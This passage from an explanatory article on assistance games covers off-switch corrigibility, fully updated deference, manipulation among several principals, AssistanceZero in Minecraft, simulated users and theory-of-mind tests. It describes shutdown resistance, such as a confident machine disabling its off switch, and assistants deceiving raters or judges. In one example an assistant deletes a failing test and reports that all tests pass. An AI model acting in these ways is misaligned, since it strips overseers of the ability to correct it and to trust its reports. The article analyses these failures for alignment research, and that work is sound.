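- **Rewarding it for shutting down.** A large enough reward makes the correct version shut down too, so the machine is useless.
- **Giving it the same reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing.** The faulty machine will then avoid the switch if it can gain even slightly by doing so, for example by using the switch's parts for something else.

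*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a related no-go result for agents that simply maximise expected reward under their beliefs. In its setting, the reward function gives positive values to some states that people consider catastrophic, much as the sign error does in Carey's example.

One reply is to give the machine a wider prior that includes the possibility of a faulty formula. Even a little doubt can be enough. Suppose the faulty machine gives the correct formula a probability of 1% and assumes that people order a shutdown 99.5% of the time when they should and 0.5% of the time when they shouldn't. After a shutdown order, the probability that its formula has the wrong sign and that continuing would be worth −50 rises from 0.5% to 50%. The expected value of continuing is then about −11, so the machine stops.

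This works only if the prior includes the error that actually occurred. Carey doubts that designers can anticipate every error that matters, or that a machine could reason about all of them. Hadfield-Menell finds a similar problem in a game where a person gives a machine orders. The machine can outperform the person only by sometimes disobeying, but if its model leaves out something the person cares about, it may keep making mistakes indefinitely.

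The machine can't always detect such an error by checking its predictions. Carey describes a machine that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the person take the good one every time and predicts her perfectly. When it takes over, it performs the bad one, and nothing in its record of predictions reveals the error.

Carey therefore wants a small, separate shutdown module whose code people can verify, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system could fit within the CIRL framework, but doesn't provide one. His figures are invented, so they don't indicate how likely a failure is, but they show that deference based on uncertainty is least reliable when the model is badly wrong, which is when people most need to be able to shut the machine down.

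### When the machine has finished learning

Critics also object that the machine defers less as it learns. A machine that is 60% confident in its choice defers to a person who errs 5% of the time, but one that is 99% confident doesn't. Once it has taken all the available evidence into account, the machine may rate its own estimate of what the person wants as more reliable than her next order. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

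Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the machine can get further information only from the person's decision. Suppose the machine, still 60% confident that the action is good, could instead use her records to check, with 99% accuracy. Disabling the switch, reading the records and then deciding is worth 5.9, while waiting for her is worth 5.5.

Defenders can reply that a machine with a good model of the person loses nothing by acting, which is correct but doesn't help her if the machine's model is bad. If its 99% confidence is justified, acting is worth 9.8 to her and waiting is worth 9.4, because deferring would only expose her to her own mistakes. If its confidence should be 60%, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.5. The machine is 99% confident in both cases, and she may have no way to tell which machine she has.

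A wide prior can also preserve deference. If the machine always leaves at least a 6% chance that it is wrong, it will keep deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time. This loses 0.4 per decision if 99% confidence was justified and gains 3.5 if only 60% was. The extra caution is worthwhile if more than about one in ten such machines is overconfident to this degree.

It is hard to keep a machine uncertain about its model of the human, because more evidence can make it almost certain of a wrong hypothesis. This happened to the machine that wrongly assumed a person could see the coffee machine. A designer would have to include alternative hypotheses that more evidence can't easily rule out, or limit the machine's confidence.

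### Several people who want different things

When a machine serves several people, it no longer shares a single reward with all of them, so some may have a reason to mislead it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), the machine tries to maximise a combined measure of everyone's reward, such as the total, while each person cares only about her own.

Suppose three flatmates share a machine that will make one kind of drink for all of them. The drinks are worth this much to them each day:

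| | Coffee | Tea | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Cal | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 14 | 8 |

Each of them shows the machine a favourite drink. The machine then makes the most popular one, or chooses at random if there is a tie. If they are all honest, each drink gets one vote, so Ann gets 3.33 on average. If she pretends to prefer coffee, it wins and she gets 4. Her lie reduces the household's average total from 10 to 8. Even honest votes don't reveal that tea would be best, because they show what people like most but not how much they like it.

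A better voting rule can't solve this in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to cases where people's demonstrations matter little compared with what the machine does afterwards. If the machine's rule involves no chance, and everyone has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, then either the rule allows only two outcomes or one person decides the outcome.

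They also tested maximum-entropy IRL in a small simulated grid, where the machine learned one reward function from two people's routes. A program calculated the second person's best route, taking into account its effect on what the machine learned. This was the route she would have taken anyway when the first person's wishes were compatible with hers, but a misleading one when they were not.

People have less reason to mislead the machine if they lose something by doing so. Suppose Ann has to drink whatever she demonstrates for a day. If the machine then makes the winning drink for one day, honesty brings her an average total of 8.33 over the two days and lying brings her 8. But if it makes that drink for a week, honesty brings her 28.33 and lying brings her 32. Fickinger and colleagues prove that long enough demonstrations make largely dishonest strategies worse than honest ones. But they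 also delay when the machine can start serving everyone.

To learn more than people's favourites, they propose a machine that carries out a person's choice only if she hasn't chosen it before. She then has a reason to reveal her second choice, her third and so on, which gives the machine a ranking but not the strength of each preference. For M options, they prove that the ratio of the best possible total to the machine's total grows no faster than √(M log M), even in the worst case.

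Conflicting wishes also complicate the off switch. Suppose an action is worth −1 to Ann and 3 to each of two other people, for a total of 5. Ann would switch the machine off, which would be good evidence that the action is bad for her, but not that it is bad for the three of them together.

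## Assistance games in large environments and with language models

Companies usually train language-model assistants without an assistance game. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Further training adjusts the language model so that its replies score highly. The usual reward model applies the softmax rule to the two replies, as the observer in the corridor did to the two cafés. The people comparing replies supply data, but they are not players whose goals the assistant has to discover as it works.

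### Ratings and shared rewards

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks of this method. First, a reply that fools the person rating it gets the same reward as one that helps, so training can reward deception. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ, so a false impression of success gets no reward. Second, rating one reply at a time discourages the assistant from asking questions.

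Suppose someone asks how to make coffee, and the assistant assigns a 60% probability that she owns a cafetière and 40% that she owns an espresso machine. The right recipe is worth 1 to her, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question reduces the value by 0.1. Guessing that she owns a cafetière has an expected value of 0.6, while asking first has a value of 0.9. But a rater who sees only the first reply compares a recipe that may be right with a question that contains no recipe. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac similarly object that approval ratings tend to neglect the later effects of each decision. Judging whole conversations instead would let raters reward useful questions, but whole conversations can mislead them too.

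*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares assistance with methods that learn a reward first and act on it afterwards. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is too busy to answer questions, and it doesn't know which filling she wants. If it had to finish learning before it acted, it could only wait or guess. Under the assistance approach, it can make the dough now, because every pie needs dough, and leave the filling until she is free.

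An assistant that learns and acts in one process can also work out which questions are worth asking. If the kitchen contains only apples, her opinion of cherries can't change what the assistant does. In the coffee example, an assistant that is 95% sure she owns a cafetière should answer without asking, since guessing is worth 0.95. The assistant can also keep learning from her ordinary behaviour while it works. If she takes the apples out of the fridge while the dough is resting, she probably wants an apple filling.

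Fixing the human's policy in advance reduces the assistance game to an ordinary POMDP, as in Fern and colleagues' earlier model. The designer still has to supply that policy, and someone has to solve the POMDP.

### A house with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans

Laidlaw and colleagues attempted this in a simplified version of *Minecraft*, a game in which players build things from blocks. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each either empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Only the human can see the plan of a house. Both the human and the assistant can move, place blocks and break them, but they can't talk.

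The plan is θ. If d(s, θ) is the smallest number of block actions that would turn the current grid into the planned house, the reward for a step is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

so a correct action earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, but describes the reward like this.) The plans come from a collection of houses that people had built in an earlier study, with some kept back for testing. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games, so exact methods like those for the cooking game are hopeless.

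The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a model-free method, which learns what to do from rewards without learning to predict what will happen. It failed, probably because an untrained assistant places most blocks incorrectly. If 30% are right, the average reward per block is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the assistant learns to build nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by stopping the human from acting and doing the work itself.

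### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules for winning and what each move will do. An assistant knows neither its reward nor what the human will do next, so the network has to predict both. It reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

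- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- a probability for each kind of block at each location in the finished house
- a probability for each action the human could take next

The third output makes the huge number of goals manageable. With ten possibilities at each of 1,100 locations, the network produces 11,000 probabilities without listing whole houses. These are enough to calculate the expected reward of an action, because each location contributes separately to the reward. If stone has a probability of 0.8 at some empty location, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Separate probabilities can't represent that two walls will match, but when the human builds one wall in brick, the network can raise the probability of brick in the other.

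The program then builds a tree of possible futures by repeating these steps:

1. It picks the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here h is the history, Q is the average result of the action so far, π is the network's probability for it, N(h) and N(h, a) count earlier tries from this point, and c sets how much to explore.
2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions and works out the new grid.
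3. It estimates the reward from the block probabilities.
4. It continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, where the network estimates the future reward.
5. It passes the result back up the branch, updates the averages and starts again.

The formula in the first step prevents the search from settling on one action too early. Suppose c is 1, the program has tried 100 actions from this point, and the network gives each of two actions a probability of 0.3. One has an average of 0.6 after 40 tries and scores 0.67. The other has an average of 0.5 after only 4 tries and scores 1.1, so the program tries it next.

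After each batch of games, training moves the action probabilities towards the choices the search made and the reward estimate towards the reward that followed. It also corrects the predictions of the plan and the human's moves using the actual ones. The designer can do this because they know θ in a simulation, though the assistant never sees it while playing.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on new houses with a simulated human who imitated recorded players.

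| Assistant | House completed | Human's block actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well when it chose actions from the network alone, so its advantage did not come from extra computation at test time. In a smaller test, a version without memory of earlier moves built nothing useful, as one would expect when those moves contain the evidence about θ.

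### Which simulated human to train with

An assistant that works well with a simulated human may fail with a real one, as the *Overcooked* agents did. The researchers therefore compared eight human models, using recordings of 18 games played by five people. Two of the models learned to build houses for reward, and the one trained with PPO approximates the softmax rule. Three imitated the recordings, and three used piKL, which combines imitation with a search for reward. The table compares four of the eight models. A lower prediction error means the model gave a higher probability to what people did.

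| Human model | Prediction error, building alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-based models predicted people badly and produced the worst assistants. This is evidence against relying on the softmax rule for long tasks made of thousands of small movements, but weaker evidence against using it for a single choice, such as between coffee and tea. The pure imitation model predicted individual moves best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The model combining the two approaches came close to people on both measures, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it for their final assistant.

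They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training resembled stages in the training of language models. One learned to predict human building from 10,000 simulated games, much as autocomplete predicts code. The other received further training on recordings of an expert human assistant, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Working with the simulated human, these two assistants built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%. AssistanceZero reduced the human's block actions from 245 to 179, while the other two reduced them by only four or five.

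In the study with people, 16 participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying orders. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Its response to corrections impressed them. When it built walls too high and the person broke one block, it broke the others in the same row.

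This is good evidence that an assistance game can work with a vast number of goals and real partners, but it doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, because the comparison included no RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that they left one out because raters would struggle to judge single actions, such as moving left instead of up. The comparison is also limited because the fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine recorded games with an expert.

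### When both players learn

AssistanceZero trains against a human model that does not learn. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who both learn over many rounds. In each round the human has a wish θ, which may differ from the previous round's, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds. Both then see the reward, which the machine in the original game never does. The assistant still can't tell what reward another response would have produced, because it doesn't know θ.

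The game of tapping the counter for coffee or tea has this form, and the two players have to develop a code while serving drinks. With 10 possible wishes and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30.5 billion, pairs of policies. Without searching through them all, the new algorithms guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T.

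The shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the human and the assistant start with a shared codebook that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the codebook and 0.01 with it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63% unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

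They solve the problem of two fast learners by having the human change strategy rarely while the assistant adapts quickly. Their guarantee, like Brafman and Tennenholtz's, requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm. The main results also assume that the sequence of wishes is fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't influence what the human will want. They prove that without this assumption there are fundamental limits on what the pair can learn.

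### Conversations as assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a language model in the same way. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be θ. One language model would play the person, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests for the program. If the person can't see some of the tests, the assistant is still rewarded for fixing bugs that she hasn't noticed. But where there are no such tests, an assistant could learn to fool the judge, which is part of the problem with ratings too.

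*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a "conversational assistance game" of this kind. The assistant can talk to the user and act in an outside environment, either of them can end the conversation, and the reward for reaching the goal arrives only at the end. The method solves the game by fixing a model of the user, which again turns the game into a POMDP. The user model is a language model whose prompt contains either the user's true intent or an intent the assistant is considering.

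In a conversation, nobody can list every possible goal in advance. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) introduced a method called GOOD, in which a language model writes candidate goals in ordinary words and revises the list during the conversation. The method then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal. The likelihood is the probability that a person with that goal, played by a language model, would have said what the user said.

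Suppose a user asks for "something warm that won't keep me awake". If herbal tea and coffee were equally likely beforehand, and someone who wants herbal tea is eight times as likely to say this as someone who wants coffee, the probability of herbal tea rises from 50% to 89%. A later version, in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), can instead ask the language model which of two sets of goals is more likely, given the conversation. Neither version can infer a goal that is not on its list.

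*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids this difficulty by not estimating goals. It warns that even slightly wrong reward functions can lead an assistant to do harm, so its assistant instead tries to increase a person's empowerment, which measures how much her actions can affect what happens later. If her choices can reliably lead to four different outcomes, she has two bits of empowerment, and if they all lead to the same one, she has none. Such an assistant would unlock the kitchen without knowing whether she wants coffee, but it would have less reason to make the coffee.

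These are research systems and proposals. There is no clear public evidence that any company has trained a deployed frontier model as an assistance game, but companies disclose too little about their training to rule it out.

### Simulated users that help too much

Training on conversations requires far more users than researchers can recruit, so language models simulate them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the standard simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed the next part of its hidden goal when asked "Is there anything else you'd like to tell me?" The assistant soon learned to repeat such questions. The remedy was to train with a stricter simulated user. *When and What to Ask* (2026) similarly has its simulated user answer only the question the assistant has just asked.

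Other simulators try to include ordinary human weaknesses. A prompt in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tells the simulated user to save effort, start with vague requests and make occasional mistakes. The prompt also says that someone who knows little about the task might not notice the assistant's errors.

Simulated users of coding assistants can also have a limited view. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) reproduces the prompt for a simulated user who can't inspect the code and knows "only what the conversation tells you". If the assistant deletes a failing test and reports that all the tests pass, this user will believe that the program works. A simulated user who saw everything would not be misled, so an assistant trained only with such users would get no practice in keeping people informed.

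### A coach with a different reward

An assistant that always helps may leave a person unable to manage alone. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the shared reward of assistance games. In its "coaching game", the learner wants to do well now, with help, while the coach is rewarded for how well she would do without help. The hidden quantity θ is her skill, which changes with practice.

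They tested this with simulated drone racing. The coach blends its own expert command with the learner's:

executed command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

If the expert would turn at 20 degrees per second, the learner at 10, and λ is 0.5, the drone turns at 15. The coach sets λ continuously, based on the learner's estimated skill and the drone's position. The coach trained with simulated learners who followed the softmax rule, with a β that increased with skill, and it earned reward whenever their skill rose.

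The 33 participants had one of three coaches for 15 laps, and flew alone before and after.

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| New coach | 27.9% | 3.52 |
| Help that fades on a fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.00 |
| Help only as needed to fly safely and finish | 6.2% | 1.11 |

The new coach's group improved significantly on both measures. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p between 0.09 and 0.16), so the evidence that this coach is better than the others is only suggestive. Nobody practised without a coach, so part of every improvement may come from practice alone.

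Wang and colleagues argue that coaching requires the assistant and the learner to have different rewards, because learners willingly rely on help. This is true of a learner who cares only about the current lap. But if she also wants to fly well alone next month, a shared reward that includes that goal would give the assistant the same reason to help less.

### Whose view of the world

These systems keep different parts of the original game.

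| System | Reward | Hidden from the machine | Model of the human | Separate human observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIRL | Shared | A fixed θ | Plans together with the machine | No |
| AssistanceZero | Shared | Plan of the house | Imitation with search | No |
| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | Shared | A wish that may change each round | A learning algorithm | No |
| *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents* | Shared | The user's intent | A language model playing the user | No |
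| Wang and colleagues | Different | The learner's skill | Softmax rule with β rising with skill | Yes, but only her skill is private |

The simulated human in AssistanceZero receives the whole grid, while a person playing *Minecraft* normally sees only what is in front of her. If she leaves a gap in a wall behind her, AssistanceZero can't represent that she hasn't seen it, and may infer that she wants a window. Only the simulated user who can't inspect the code clearly sees less than the assistant does, and a sentence in a prompt sets that limit, without any explicit calculation of what the user would see.

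A language model might fill this gap if it could infer other people's goals and beliefs. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can infer goals by giving them a few moves with lettered blocks and a list of possible goals. In one example, after three moves that put A on S and C on A, a model correctly picked the goal containing that stack. In another, after a single move that put O on R, a model gave every goal the same likelihood because the move could be a step towards many of them.

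That reasoning ignores how much more likely the move is under some goals than others. Suppose there are four equally probable goals, and a person makes this move 50% of the time if she wants O on R and 10% of the time otherwise. Seeing the move should then raise the probability of that goal from 25% to 62.5%. These two answers illustrate the reasoning but don't show how often models make the mistake.

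Language models can also ask about a person's goal. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), Mistral asked an average of six questions, Qwen four and Gemma two. DeepSeek, another language model, played the person and often answered by listing every part of the goal. A model that identifies the goal after such an answer may just have copied the list, so the experiment is a weak test of inference.

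A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared OpenAI models on a false-belief task, in which a person doesn't know that an object has moved from a blue container. GPT-5 assigned a probability of almost 100% to her looking in the blue container, even when it had the object's actual location. GPT-4o-mini assigned only 12 to 35%, and seemed to answer where the object could be instead of where she thought it was. GPT-4o assigned 43% without the new location and about 77% with it, although her belief was the same in both cases.

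GPT-5's result shows that it can keep its own knowledge apart from someone else's in this task, and it gave similar answers when the task included pictures. The result doesn't show whether GPT-5 simulates the other person's viewpoint or recognises a kind of story that psychologists have used for decades. A better test would keep the story familiar but change what the person can see. If the kitchen cupboards had glass doors, she would see the coffee on the right when she came back after the swap, and go there. A model that had only learned the usual pattern would still predict that she would go to the left.

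The test would also need to cover newer models. *CogToM* (2026), a broader set of theory-of-mind tasks, compares 22 models, but the newest, including GPT-5.1, date from 2025.
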